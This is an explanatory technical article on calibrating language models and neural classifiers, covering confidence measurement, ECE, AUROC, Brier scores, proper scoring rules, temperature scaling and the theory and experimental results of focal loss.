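# Training losses for calibrating large language models: focal loss, Kolmogorov–Smirnov recalibration and consistency objectives

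## What does it mean for a language model to be calibrated?

A large language model is a neural network that writes text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. It can also give a confidence with each answer, which is a number for how likely the answer is to be right. A model is calibrated when its confidence matches how often it is right. For example, 80% of the answers it gives with 80% confidence are correct.

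*On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (Guo, Pleiss and colleagues, 2017) defines perfect calibration as P(correct | confidence = p) = p for every p between 0 and 1. No real model meets this condition exactly, and no finite test could confirm that one did, so researchers estimate how far a model falls short. One of the paper's examples is a medical diagnosis system that should pass a case to a doctor when its confidence is low. This is sensible only if the system is more likely to be wrong when its confidence is low.

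Researchers try to improve calibration in two ways. One is to change the loss, the quantity that training minimizes, so that the model is calibrated by the end of training. The other is to correct the trained model's confidence without changing the model itself.

### From output scores to probabilities

At each step a language model computes one output score, also called a logit, for every token in its vocabulary. The softmax function turns these scores into probabilities. It raises e (about 2.718) to the power of each score and divides each result by the sum of all of them:

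p_k = e^(z_k) / Σ_j e^(z_j)

Suppose a model answering a multiple-choice question scores the letters A, B, C and D at 4, 2, 1 and 0, and we ignore all other tokens. Raising e to each score gives 54.6, 7.4, 2.7 and 1, which add up to 65.7. Dividing each by this total gives probabilities of 83% for A, 11% for B, 4% for C and 2% for D.

Adding the same amount to all four scores does not change the probabilities, because softmax depends only on the differences between scores. Multiplying the scores changes those differences. Doubling them to 8, 4, 2 and 0 raises the probability of A from 83% to 98%, though the ranking of the four letters stays the same. Both the usual explanation of overconfidence and the most common remedy for it are based on this effect of scaling.

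### Where to read a model's confidence

For a multiple-choice question, the obvious measure of a model's confidence is the probability it assigns to the answer letter. For longer answers, the token probabilities must be combined. Their product is the probability of that exact wording, which shrinks with each extra token. For example, three tokens with probabilities 0.9, 0.8 and 0.5 have a product of 0.36. *Same Answer, Different Confidence* (Kim and Kang, 2026) instead uses the geometric mean, which is 0.71 in this example, so that answers are not penalized for their length.

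A token score still applies to a string of words rather than to its meaning. "Paris" and "It's Paris" are the same answer, but the model divides its probability between them. In *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025) instead ask a model the same question 50 times, group the replies by meaning, and take the share of the largest group as the confidence. If 35 of the 50 replies amount to Paris, confidence is 70%. This method requires 50 runs for every question, and using fewer makes the estimate coarser. With five samples, confidence can only be a multiple of 20%, as *How Uncertainty Estimation Scales with Sampling in Reasoning Models* (2026) points out.

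One can also ask the model to state its confidence. Kim and Kang's prompt requests a best guess and the probability, from 0.0 to 1.0, that the guess is correct. A hybrid method, P(True), shows the model an answer, asks whether it is correct, and uses the probability of the token "true" as the confidence. *Towards Reliable Medical LLMs* (2026) compared 27 variants of these methods, ten based on token probabilities, thirteen on agreement among samples, and four on the model's stated confidence.

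The choice of how to read a model's confidence has large effects. Kim and Kang tested five open instruction-tuned models (models trained further to follow requests) on four question-answering datasets. They kept each answer, its stated confidence and its mark as right or wrong fixed, and changed only the text in front of the answer when they read its token probability. The average token score was 0.149 after a bare question and 0.732 after the prompt that had produced the answer. The ranking of answers also changed, and in 8 of the 20 combinations of model and dataset, the new text reversed whether the token score or the stated confidence looked better calibrated. A calibration figure therefore describes a model together with one way of reading its confidence, and two papers that use different ways may not be measuring the same thing.

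Calibration is even harder to measure for open-ended writing. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (2026) observes that when many different answers are valid, there is no single target text whose probability one could measure, and correctness becomes hard to define. Short questions with checkable answers avoid both problems, which helps explain why so many calibration experiments use them.

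### Measuring calibration and discrimination

The usual summary of calibration is the expected calibration error, or ECE. Sort the answers into bins by confidence, for instance 0–10%, 10–20% and so on. In each bin, take the difference between average confidence and the share of answers that were right. Then average these differences, weighting each bin by the number of answers in it:

ECE = Σ_b (n_b / N) × |accuracy(b) − confidence(b)|

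A bin that holds a fifth of all answers, with average confidence of 85% and accuracy of 75%, adds 0.2 × 0.10 = 0.02 to the expected calibration error. A reliability diagram plots accuracy against confidence for the same bins. Points below the diagonal indicate overconfidence, and points above it indicate underconfidence.

The result depends somewhat on the number of bins. In *Calibration of Neural Networks*, Vasilev and D'yakonov (2023) call this the main problem with measures of this type. The Kolmogorov–Smirnov error needs no bins because it compares running totals. In Kim and Kang's data, though, switching to another estimator of calibration error shifted their comparison by only 0.005 to 0.027, while changing the prompt shifted it by 0.287.

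Calibration alone does not make confidence useful. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) borrows an illustration from the statistician Dawid, in which a weather forecaster is calibrated if it rains on about 30% of the days with a 30% forecast, and likewise for every other percentage. In a town where it rains on 30% of days, a forecaster could meet this standard by announcing 30% every morning, but the forecast would not help anyone decide when to carry an umbrella.

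That forecaster lacks discrimination, which means having higher confidence in right answers than in wrong ones. The standard measure is AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* (2026) explains AUROC as how often you would win a bet that a randomly drawn right answer has higher confidence than a randomly drawn wrong one. A tie counts as half a win (*Evaluating Persistent Calibration under Evolving Model Knowledge*, 2026), so a model that ranks at random scores 0.5.

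The Brier score depends on both properties. It is the average squared difference between the confidence in each answer and the outcome, which is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. A lower score is better.

A small example shows how these measures can differ. Two models each answer 20 questions and get 12 right. Model A gives every answer 60% confidence. Model B gives ten answers 90% confidence, and nine of those are right; it gives the other ten 30%, and three are right. Confidence equals accuracy in every bin for both models, so both have an ECE of zero.

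AUROC compares the confidence in each of the 12 right answers with the confidence in each of the 8 wrong ones, which makes 96 pairs, and counts a tie as half. Model A ties on all of them and scores 0.5. Model B gives the right answer higher confidence in 63 pairs, equal confidence in 30 and lower confidence in 3, so its AUROC is (63 + 15) / 96, or 0.81. Model C in the table is Model B with ten points added to every confidence.

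| Model | Accuracy | ECE | AUROC | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: always 60% | 60% | 0 | 0.50 | 0.24 |
| B: 90% or 30% | 60% | 0 | 0.81 | 0.15 |
| C: 100% or 40% | 60% | 0.10 | 0.81 | 0.16 |

Someone using Model B could send the ten doubtful answers to a human expert and keep ten that are 90% accurate. With Model A, they would have no basis for choosing which answers to send. Model C ranks the answers as well as Model B does, but its confidence is too high throughout, and AUROC does not measure this.

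*EpiCaR* (2026) notes that the Brier score splits into calibration, resolution and uncertainty, which explains the values in the Brier column. Uncertainty depends only on overall accuracy and is 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.24 here. Resolution is the credit for separating answers into groups whose accuracy differs from the average. It is 0.09 for Models B and C and 0 for Model A. The calibration term is a penalty, which is 0.01 for Model C. Model C's Brier score is therefore 0.24 − 0.09 + 0.01 = 0.16.

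Something close to Model A occurs in practice. *Annotation-Efficient Universal Honesty Alignment* (2025) compared two ways of training a language model to estimate its own confidence, EliCal and Cal-Only. Both reached similarly low ECE in most cases, so ECE alone did little to distinguish them. But with little labelled data, Cal-Only had a lower AUROC, apparently because its estimates stayed near the model's average accuracy.

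Researchers disagree about whether calibration or ranking matters more. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* treats ranking as less useful in deployment, because users act on the numbers. *How Uncertainty Estimation Scales with Sampling in Reasoning Models* evaluates with AUROC alone, because stated confidence is often on the wrong scale even when its order is sound. Which property matters more depends on the use, but poor calibration is easier to repair than poor ranking. A single adjustment after training would turn Model C into Model B, but it could not do the same for Model A, which has only one number to relabel.

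### Cross-entropy and proper scoring rules

Language models learn from text by minimizing cross-entropy. For each token in the training text, the loss is the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gave that token. In the multiple-choice example above, the loss is 0.19 if the right letter is A, to which the model gave 83% probability, and 2.19 if it is B, which got 11%.

Statisticians call losses of this kind scoring rules, which grade a stated probability against the outcome. Gneiting and Raftery (2005), in *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation*, call a rule proper if a forecaster gets the best expected score by reporting the true distribution, and strictly proper if no other report does as well. They treat scores as quantities to maximise. Most recent work treats them as losses to minimise, according to *Proper scoring rules for estimation* (2025), as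 does machine learning.

A case with two outcomes is enough to see why cross-entropy qualifies. Let an answer be right with true probability q, and let the model state p. With probability q the loss is −ln p, and otherwise it is −ln(1 − p), so the expected loss is

L(p) = −q ln p − (1 − q) ln(1 − p)

The slope of this curve is −q/p + (1 − q)/(1 − p). Setting it to zero gives q(1 − p) = p(1 − q), which simplifies to p = q. The slope is negative below that point and positive above it, so p = q is the only minimum. The expected Brier score, q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p², has the same minimum because its slope is 2(p − q).

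Not every reasonable-looking loss has this property. The plain distance between confidence and outcome, without the square, does not. Here are the expected losses when the true probability is 0.7:

| Stated probability | Cross-entropy | Brier score | Plain distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.693 | 0.250 | 0.500 |
| 0.70 | 0.611 | 0.210 | 0.420 |
| 0.90 | 0.765 | 0.250 | 0.340 |
| 0.99 | 1.389 | 0.294 | 0.304 |

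Cross-entropy and the Brier score, the two proper rules in the table, are both lowest at a stated probability of 0.70. The plain distance keeps falling until the stated probability reaches 1, so a model trained on it would learn to state a probability of 1 for anything more likely than not. Raising the stated probability from 0.90 to 0.99 increases the Brier score only slightly but nearly doubles the cross-entropy, which grows without limit as a model approaches certainty in something that may be false.

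### How training on a proper loss can still give overconfidence

Guo and colleagues found in 2017 that many models trained on cross-entropy were not calibrated, even though this loss is lowest at the true probabilities. On CIFAR-100, a collection of small photographs in 100 classes, a 110-layer image classifier had an ECE of 16.5%, with average confidence well above its accuracy. A much older and smaller five-layer design had an ECE of 4.9%.

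Theory and result differ because the calculation above concerns expected loss across all the cases a model might meet, while training lowers the loss on a fixed set of examples, each with one recorded answer. A large enough network can learn to classify nearly all of these examples correctly, but the loss is still above zero at that point. An example's loss is 0.105 when the model gives the right class a probability of 0.9, 0.010 at 0.99 and 0.001 at 0.999. Training can therefore keep lowering the loss by making the model more confident in answers that are already right, and the easy way to do this is to enlarge the network's weights. Larger weights spread the output scores apart, much as doubling the scores raised the probability of the letter A from 83% to 98%.

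Continued training also makes a network more confident in its wrong answers on new data. Mukhoti, Kulharia and colleagues, in *Calibrating Deep Neural Networks using Focal Loss*, observed this in a 50-layer image classifier trained for 350 passes through CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes. After pass 150, the loss on the training images kept falling, but the loss on test images rose, and calibration error rose with it. The increase in test loss came entirely from images the network misclassified, because it was growing more confident in all its predictions, including the wrong ones. On the images it classified correctly, the loss kept falling. They also point out that cross-entropy reaches its minimum on the training set only as the weights grow to infinity, so training keeps pushing the network's confidence up.

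Accuracy can improve even as test loss gets worse, which is why practitioners let training continue. In one of Guo and colleagues' runs on CIFAR-100, test error fell from 29% to 27% while test loss rose.

This account fits image classifiers well, but it may not be complete. Guo and colleagues found that greater depth, greater width and weaker weight decay (a penalty on large weights) were all associated with worse calibration, but did not claim that they caused it. Mattei and Loureiro add in *The Well-Tempered Classifier* (2026) that in theoretical work on simpler models, calibration does not worsen steadily as the number of parameters grows.

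### Temperature scaling

If training has spread the scores apart, temperature scaling can shrink them again. It divides every output score by a single number T, the temperature, before softmax turns the scores into probabilities. The model's weights don't change.

For the multiple-choice question with scores 4, 2, 1 and 0, a temperature of 2 gives scores of 2, 1, 0.5 and 0:

| Answer | Score | Probability at T = 1 | Score ÷ 2 | Probability at T = 2 |
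|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4 | 83% | 2 | 58% |
| B | 2 | 11% | 1 | 21% |
| C | 1 | 4% | 0.5 | 13% |
| D | 0 | 2% | 0 | 8% |

A temperature above 1 flattens the probabilities, which approach 25% each as T grows, while a temperature below 1 sharpens them towards certainty. Dividing all the scores by the same positive number doesn't change which is largest, so the chosen answer and the accuracy stay the same at any temperature. Mattei and Loureiro prove that temperature scaling is the only linear correction to the scores with this guarantee.

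To choose T, one computes the model's scores once on questions with known answers that it did not train on, then searches for the T with the lowest cross-entropy. Suppose each question has two options and the model's preferred option always leads by 2 points. Softmax turns that lead into 88% confidence, but the model is right on only 70% of the questions. The average loss is 0.727 at T = 1, 0.613 at T = 2 and 0.624 at T = 4. The lowest loss, 0.611, comes at T = 2.36, where the lead shrinks to 0.85 and confidence is exactly 70%. This is the same minimum as in the earlier table. Real questions have leads of many sizes, so a single T is normally a compromise.

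The best temperature is easy to find because, as Mattei and Loureiro show, the loss has a single minimum whenever the model gets at least one held-out question wrong. If it gets them all right, the best temperature goes to zero and the correction makes the model completely certain. This is a risk when the held-out set is small, and one remedy they mention is to forbid temperatures below 1.

Temperature scaling is crude, but it worked strikingly well in Guo and colleagues' tests, cutting the ECE of the 110-layer classifier on CIFAR-100 from 16.5% to 1.3%. A far more flexible correction, which adjusts a full matrix of numbers instead of just one, overfitted the held-out images and raised the ECE to 25.5%. On small text classifiers, temperature scaling did about as well as other methods, and it roughly halved the ECE on news articles in 20 categories, from 8.0% to 4.1%. All of these results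 assume that the held-out data is of the same kind as the test data, which is often not true in practice.

Temperature scaling has a limited effect on discrimination. *EpiCaR* describes AUROC as unaffected by temperature, which is exactly true when there are two options. With more options, changing the temperature can change which questions have the higher confidence. For example, if one question has scores of 4, 3, −10 and −10 and another has 4, 1, 1 and 1, their leading answers get 73% and 87% at T = 1, but 62% and 60% at T = 2. Such swaps are a side effect, and the method does not favour those that improve the ranking. Consistent with this, *Annotation-Efficient Universal Honesty Alignment* found that corrections based on temperature scaling were competitive on ECE but still had poor AUROC.

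The word "temperature" causes confusion because it also refers to a setting in many language-model services that lets users make the text more or less varied. The formula is the same, but users choose the number by taste, without using labelled data.

### Why pretraining alone can produce calibration

A base model is a language model that has only been through pretraining, the first stage of training, in which it learns to predict the next token across a huge body of text. Pretraining doesn't explicitly target calibration, but several groups have found base models well calibrated. The explanation lies in cross-entropy, the loss used in pretraining.

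Kalai and colleagues give a short version of the argument. One can take all the texts to which a model assigns more than some threshold probability, multiply their probabilities by a common factor, and rescale so that all probabilities sum to one. If the model gives that group too much or too little total probability, compared with how often such texts occur, then some factor other than 1 would lower the loss. A model flexible enough to learn this adjustment should therefore finish training with little error of this kind. The argument covers only a single threshold, so its conclusion is weaker than a low ECE. They also show that a base model calibrated in this sense must still make some errors.

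Nakkiran and colleagues apply the idea to the meanings of answers rather than to strings of text. They measure confidence as the share of a model's samples that agree on an answer. Suppose that whenever 70% of the samples agree, the answer is right only 60% of the time. The model could then lower its loss by giving somewhat less probability to every wording of that answer in those cases. They prove that a model is calibrated in this sense if and only if no adjustment of this kind would reduce its loss.

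The rest of the argument is less certain because it depends on two assumptions. The first is that pretraining makes all the easy improvements, which is plausible but so far only partly supported by theory. The second is that the adjustment is easy, which may not be true for a model that writes token by token. To make "The capital of France is Paris" less likely as a whole, the model has to start adjusting at "The". It can do so only if it can predict the distribution of its own answers before writing anything, though it doesn't need to know which answer is correct.

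From this they derived three predictions. Base models that answer directly should be calibrated. Training with a loss other than cross-entropy may break the calibration. Chain-of-thought, in which a model writes out its reasoning before it answers, may also break it, because the model cannot predict its answer before it starts reasoning. They tested the predictions in more than 650 experiments with open models of 0.5 to 72 billion parameters, on two sets of mathematics problems and two of factual questions.

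Nearly all the base models that answered directly were well calibrated, whether they replied in a word or in a full sentence. Size made no visible difference, and even models with under a billion parameters did well. Many of the instruction-tuned models were miscalibrated, mostly towards overconfidence. The base model Mistral-7B stayed fairly well calibrated after supervised fine-tuning, which still uses cross-entropy, but not after it then went through direct preference optimization, which trains on judgments of which of two answers is better.

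Chain-of-thought made the models poorly calibrated on the mathematics problems, and the base models were unexpectedly underconfident. On grade-school problems, the most common answer among the samples was almost always right but had only a weak plurality, so the confidence was far below the accuracy.

They also tested the proposed mechanism more directly. They added a small set of trainable weights to five base models of different sizes, and trained these weights to give immediately the answer the model would eventually have produced. The easier this was to learn, the better calibrated the original model tended to be. This is only a correlation across 15 data points from one dataset, but it is consistent with the theory, which the test could have contradicted.

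The theory covers only questions resembling the pretraining text. Nakkiran and colleagues would expect miscalibration on TruthfulQA, a set of questions built around common human misconceptions, but they did not test this. The theory also doesn't cover confidence that a model states in words, which is much less well calibrated. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense, 2026) tested six open base models on MMLU, a benchmark of multiple-choice questions from 57 disciplines. Their ECE was between 0.04 and 0.10 when confidence was read from the probabilities of the answer letters, and between 0.17 and 0.52 when the models were asked for a percentage.

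Base language models and image classifiers both learn from cross-entropy, but base language models avoid the overconfidence of image classifiers. Nakkiran and colleagues attribute this to differences in training practice. Developers of language models watch the loss on held-out text and stop before it rises, while developers of image classifiers care about accuracy and often keep training as the test loss gets worse. If this is correct, cross-entropy alone does not cause overconfidence, and calibration depends a good deal on when training stops and what is done to the model afterward.

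Later training often damages calibration. Across the same six models, instruction tuning together with the chat format raised accuracy by about 5 percentage points and the ECE of the answer letters by about 16. This is the main reason for changing the loss, in the hope that a model can keep the gains of later training and its confidence can still match its accuracy.

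## How does focal loss change what a model learns?

Focal loss multiplies cross-entropy by a factor that shrinks as the model becomes more confident in the correct answer:

FL(p) = −(1 − p)^γ ln p

Here p is the probability the model gives to the correct answer, and γ (gamma) is a number, zero or greater, that the developer chooses. When γ = 0, the factor is 1, so focal loss is ordinary cross-entropy.

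Lin, Goyal and colleagues (2017), in *Focal Loss for Dense Object Detection*, designed focal loss to make object detectors more accurate and did not consider calibration. The detectors they targeted examine about 100,000 regions of each photograph, nearly all of them background. A patch of plain sky is easy to classify, but cross-entropy still gives it a small loss, and many such losses can add up to more than the losses from the few regions that contain an object.

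Suppose a model gives the correct class a probability of p = 0.9 for each of 100,000 background regions and p = 0.1 for each of 100 object regions. Under cross-entropy, the background adds about 10,500 to the total loss and the objects add 230. With γ = 2, the value that worked best for Lin and colleagues, the background adds 105 and the objects add 187.

The factor matters for calibration because a classifier trained on cross-entropy becomes overconfident largely by growing more certain of examples it already gets right. Under focal loss, this added certainty lowers the loss much less.

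### A weaker gradient for confident answers

Training changes a model's weights according to the slope, or gradient, of the loss, so the slope matters more than the size of the loss itself. For cross-entropy, the slope with respect to p is −1/p. For focal loss, the product rule gives

dFL/dp = −(1 − p)^γ / p + γ(1 − p)^(γ−1) ln p

Taking out the cross-entropy slope, −1/p, leaves the factor

g(p, γ) = (1 − p)^γ − γp(1 − p)^(γ−1) ln p

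The rest of the calculation, from p back to the weights, is the same for both losses, so the focal gradient for an example is its cross-entropy gradient multiplied by g. With γ = 3 and p = 0.25, the two terms are 0.422 and 0.585, so g is about 1.0 and the gradient is almost the same as with cross-entropy. At p = 0.9, the terms are 0.001 and 0.003, so g is about 0.004 and the example has almost no influence on the weights.

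| Probability of the correct answer | g at γ = 1 | g at γ = 3 | g at γ = 7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 1.13 | 1.29 | 1.33 |
| 0.25 | 1.10 | 1.01 | 0.57 |
| 0.50 | 0.85 | 0.38 | 0.046 |
| 0.75 | 0.47 | 0.056 | 0.0004 |
| 0.90 | 0.19 | 0.004 | 0.0000008 |

In the top row, focal loss has a stronger gradient than cross-entropy for examples the model gets badly wrong, even though the loss itself is never larger. The gradient is stronger when p is below 0.37 for γ = 1 and below about 0.25 for γ = 3.

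Mukhoti and colleagues saw both effects in the weights of 50-layer image classifiers. Early in training, the last layer's weights were larger with focal loss than with cross-entropy. The order reversed between passes 150 and 250, which is when the cross-entropy network started becoming miscalibrated.

They found something similar in a model with only two weights, which they trained to separate two classes of points after flipping 10% of the labels. Cross-entropy and focal loss led to the same boundary between the classes, but cross-entropy produced much larger weights. The model trained with cross-entropy gave nearly all its mistakes more than 90% confidence, while the focal loss model gave its mistakes far less.

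The last column of the table shows that at γ = 7 the gradient has almost vanished by p = 0.5, when the model gives the correct class a probability of only 50%. Komisarenko and Kull (2024), in *Improving Calibration by Relating Focal Loss, Temperature Scaling, and Properness*, trained 50-layer image classifiers with γ = 7, and they learned reasonably well, although Mukhoti and colleagues had expected training to fail at such values. Accuracy was lower than with cross-entropy on CIFAR-100 (76.3% versus 77.6%) and CIFAR-10 (93.1% versus 95.0%), but higher on Tiny-ImageNet, a harder set of photographs in 200 classes (50.9% versus 49.9%).

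### The entropy bound

Mukhoti and colleagues also explain focal loss in terms of entropy, a measure of how widely a distribution spreads its probability. Entropy is zero when one answer has all the probability, and highest when all answers have equal shares. They prove that for γ of at least 1,

FL ≥ KL(q‖p̂) − γH(p̂)

where q is the target distribution, p̂ is the model's distribution and H is entropy. KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the model's distribution is from the target. When the target puts everything on one recorded answer, as it usually does in classification, KL is the same as cross-entropy.

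In that case the proof is short. Bernoulli's inequality states that (1 − p)^γ ≥ 1 − γp. Multiplying both sides by −ln p, which is never negative, gives

FL ≥ −ln p − γ(−p ln p)

The term in brackets is the correct answer's contribution to the entropy. The other answers' contributions can't be negative, so subtracting the whole entropy instead can only lower the right-hand side, which gives the bound.

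Minimizing focal loss is usually understood as fitting the labels while rewarding the model for spreading out its probability. This intuition is helpful, but the lower bound behind it is loose. With two outcomes, p = 0.5 and γ = 3, focal loss is 0.087 and the bound is −1.39. When the loss is this far above the bound, reducing the loss may not change the bound much.

Shah, Cardone and Dytso (2026), in *Functional Properties of the Focal-Entropy*, give a firmer result about the probabilities that minimise the expected loss. When the number of possible answers is finite, these probabilities have at least as much entropy as the true ones, with an exception for very rare answers. As γ grows, they approach a uniform distribution. A very large γ is therefore harmful because it both weakens the gradient and moves the model's target towards a uniform guess.

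### Why focal loss is not a proper scoring rule

A case with two outcomes shows that the expected focal loss, unlike that of a proper scoring rule, is not lowest at the true probabilities. Suppose the same kind of input occurs 100 times in the training data and the answer is "yes" in 80 of them. For a stated probability p of "yes", the expected focal loss with γ = 2 is

L(p) = −0.8(1 − p)² ln p − 0.2p² ln(1 − p)

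| Stated probability | Expected cross-entropy | Expected focal loss, γ = 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.693 | 0.173 |
| 0.63 | 0.568 | 0.130 |
| 0.70 | 0.526 | 0.144 |
| 0.80 | 0.500 | 0.213 |
| 0.90 | 0.545 | 0.374 |

Cross-entropy is lowest at the true value of 0.80, while focal loss is lowest near 0.63. Moving from 0.63 to 0.80 lowers the focal loss by only 0.05 when the answer is "yes", because the factor has already made that loss small. The same move raises the loss by 0.64 when the answer is "no", and "no" answers are common enough for this increase to outweigh the reduction.

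*On Focal Loss for Class-Posterior Probability Estimation* (Charoenphakdee, Vongkulbhisal and colleagues, 2020) proves that focal loss is not strictly proper for any γ above zero. The paper also proves that a model that minimized the loss would still rank answers correctly from most to least likely. Its confidence would be wrong, but it would lose no accuracy.

The confidence that minimizes focal loss is too low whenever the top answer's true probability is between 0.5 and 1. Below 0.5 it can also be too high, which the entropy bound does not predict. Charoenphakdee and colleagues show examples of this overconfidence with 1,000 classes, and found it with as few as five when γ was tiny.

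According to Shah and colleagues, focal loss lowers large probabilities, raises middling ones, and sometimes makes very small ones even smaller. They call this last effect over-suppression. It cannot occur with two outcomes, but they found an example with four. Over-suppression disappears once γ is large enough.

They also checked whether a real network learns these distorted probabilities. They reduced each handwritten digit in the MNIST dataset to two features with four levels each, and trained a small network with focal loss (γ = 1) to predict whether a digit was a 1. With only 16 possible inputs and 60,000 images, they could estimate the true probability of a 1 for each input by counting. The network's outputs were within 0.017 of the values the theory predicts from those counts.

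Larger networks rarely see the same input many times. Mukhoti and colleagues point out that when an input has a single recorded answer, focal loss, like cross-entropy, is lowest when the network gives that answer a probability of 1. Focal loss's distortion of the probabilities matters only when the network has to make similar predictions for similar inputs with different answers. A network large enough to memorize every training example can avoid this distortion on those examples.

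### Recovering the true probabilities

Because the distortion follows a known formula, one can reverse it. At the lowest expected loss, moving a little probability from one answer to another must bring no gain. If answer i has true probability η_i and the model gives it p_i, the benefit of raising p_i slightly is η_i × g(p_i, γ) / p_i. These benefits must be equal for all answers, so η_i is proportional to p_i / g(p_i, γ). Dividing by the total gives the correction of Charoenphakdee and colleagues:

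η_i = [p_i / g(p_i, γ)] / Σ_j [p_j / g(p_j, γ)]

The g that rescales the gradient also gives the correction. In the two-outcome example, the model's probabilities are 0.627 for "yes" and 0.373 for "no", and the values of g are 0.357 and 0.854. Dividing each probability by its g gives 1.75 and 0.44. Dividing 1.75 by their sum, 2.19, gives a corrected probability of 0.80 for "yes". The correction needs no held-out data or tuning, and it never changes the chosen answer.

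Charoenphakdee and colleagues first tested the correction on artificial data with three classes, where they knew the true probabilities. Small networks trained with focal loss were underconfident. Temperature scaling brought their probabilities closer to the true ones but left a large gap, while the correction removed nearly all the error. On real photographs, the correction helped on SVHN, a large collection of house-number images, but made a 110-layer classifier worse on CIFAR-10. The formula assumes that training has reached the minimum of the expected loss, an assumption that fails when a network has overfitted its training set.

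### How built-in underconfidence can offset overfitting

Komisarenko and Kull derive the same formula in a different way. They prove that focal loss is equivalent to a proper loss applied after a fixed map that raises confidence. In the example, the network outputs 0.63, the map turns this into 0.80, and the proper loss is computed on 0.80. Training therefore favors a network whose outputs would be right after the map is applied. But developers normally use the network without the map, so they get 0.63.

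Focal loss can make a network underconfident on its training data, but this can improve calibration on new data, where overfitting makes the network overconfident. The two errors cancel if they are about the same size.

The size of the effect is easiest to see by comparing the map with temperature scaling. With two options, 63% confidence means that the preferred option leads by 0.52 points, and 80% means a lead of 1.39. The map has multiplied the lead by 2.7, which is what a temperature of 0.37 would do. Komisarenko and Kull prove that for two outcomes the map always lies between two temperatures:

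1/(γ + 1) and 1/(γ + 1 − ½ ln(γ + 1))

For γ = 2 these are 0.33 and 0.41. Leaving out the map then has a similar effect to dividing the scores by a temperature of about 2.7. Shah and colleagues obtain a similar bound for this flattening, with a temperature between γ and γ + 1.

A single temperature matches the map less closely when there are more than two outcomes. With three, Komisarenko and Kull found that the best temperature missed the map by up to 8 percentage points at large γ. They put the map's temperature at roughly 0.4 to 0.5 for the usual settings. Networks trained with cross-entropy typically need a temperature of about 2 to 2.5 after training. The product of the two temperatures is about 1, so a network trained with focal loss would need no further correction. This estimate is rough because it assumes that a network overfits equally under both losses, whereas focal loss's weaker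 gradient should itself reduce overfitting.

The experiments of Charoenphakdee and colleagues support the idea that focal loss offsets the overconfidence caused by overfitting. If so, a network that overfits more should need a larger γ. On CIFAR-10, the γ with the lowest ECE was 0 for an 8-layer classifier, 1 for a 20-layer one and 2 for a 110-layer one. When they trained the 110-layer classifier on only a tenth of the data, the best value was 3. Cross-entropy gave better calibration than focal loss on most of 30 further datasets. Focal loss seems to improve calibration when there is overconfidence to offset and to worsen it otherwise.

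Since the map and temperature scaling differ when there are several classes, Komisarenko and Kull combined them into a recalibration method called focal temperature scaling. It divides the scores by a temperature T, applies softmax and then the map, with both T and γ fitted on held-out data. It works on any trained classifier, including one trained with cross-entropy.

They tested it on 50-layer image classifiers and averaged the results over five training runs. For networks trained with cross-entropy, it lowered ECE from 3.01% with ordinary temperature scaling to 2.13% on CIFAR-100, and from 5.57% to 3.66% on Tiny-ImageNet. Networks trained with focal loss at γ = 3 did better on both datasets with ordinary temperature scaling alone, at 1.28% and 2.21%. On CIFAR-10, however, cross-entropy with ordinary temperature scaling did better than focal loss, with an ECE of 1.03% against 1.48%.

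### The 2020 results on image and text classifiers

Focal loss became known as a calibration method through the 2020 experiments of Mukhoti and colleagues. They compared it with alternatives including cross-entropy, the Brier score, label smoothing and a penalty on calibration error. They trained four image classifier designs on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, one of them also on Tiny-ImageNet, and two small text classifiers, neither of which was a pretrained language model. One text classifier was a convolutional network that sorted news articles into 20 categories. The other judged whether film reviews were positive, using a Tree-LSTM, an older type of network that follows a sentence's grammatical structure.

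The focal results below use a γ that varies between examples. All figures are ECE in percent.

| Model and data | Cross-entropy | Focal loss | Cross-entropy, temperature-scaled | Focal loss, temperature-scaled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, CIFAR-100 | 17.52 | 4.50 | 3.42 | 2.00 |
| ResNet-110, CIFAR-100 | 19.05 | 8.56 | 4.43 | 4.12 |
| ResNet-110, CIFAR-10 | 4.41 | 1.87 | 1.09 | 1.07 |
| ResNet-50, Tiny-ImageNet | 15.32 | 1.76 | 5.48 | 1.76 |
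| Convolutional network, news articles | 17.92 | 6.92 | 2.39 | 2.19 |
| Tree-LSTM, film reviews | 7.37 | 9.19 | 2.62 | 1.83 |

Before temperature scaling, focal loss greatly improves calibration in every test except the film reviews. For ResNet-50, a 50-layer design, on CIFAR-100, it lowers ECE by 13 percentage points. After temperature scaling both networks, the difference is 1.4 points, and in several other rows it is a fraction of a point. Fitting a single number after training therefore achieves most of what focal loss does in these tests, with Tiny-ImageNet the clearest exception.

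A proper loss can also provide much of the benefit. The same ResNet-50, trained on CIFAR-100 with the Brier score, had an ECE of 6.52%, which fell to 3.64% after temperature scaling. Like focal loss, the Brier score falls only slightly when a model moves from high confidence in the correct class to near certainty.

On the film reviews, focal loss overcorrected for overconfidence. The focal model's best temperature was 0.7, a sign of underconfidence. Calibration depended heavily on γ. Before temperature scaling, a fixed γ of 3 gave an ECE of 16.05%, while a fixed γ of 2 gave 3.05%, much better than cross-entropy.

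Accuracy changed little in most cases. The error rate of ResNet-50 on CIFAR-100 was 23.3% with cross-entropy and 23.2% with focal loss, though the error rate on the news articles rose from 26.7% to 28.0%. Stopping training early is an alternative, since it also limits overconfidence. Mukhoti and colleagues tried this on CIFAR-10, choosing the stopping point by calibration error, loss or accuracy on held-out images. Focal loss had lower test error and ECE than cross-entropy under all three rules. Stopping the cross-entropy network at its best-calibrated point improved its ECE but made it considerably less accurate.

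They also tested whether classifiers trained on CIFAR-10 were less certain about unfamiliar images, using house numbers from SVHN as the test images and output entropy as the measure of uncertainty. For ResNet-110, AUROC was 0.617 with cross-entropy, not far above chance, and 0.908 with focal loss. For a Wide-ResNet, which has fewer but wider layers, the scores were 0.968 and 0.983. Temperature scaling did not help ResNet-110, whose cross-entropy score fell to 0.597.

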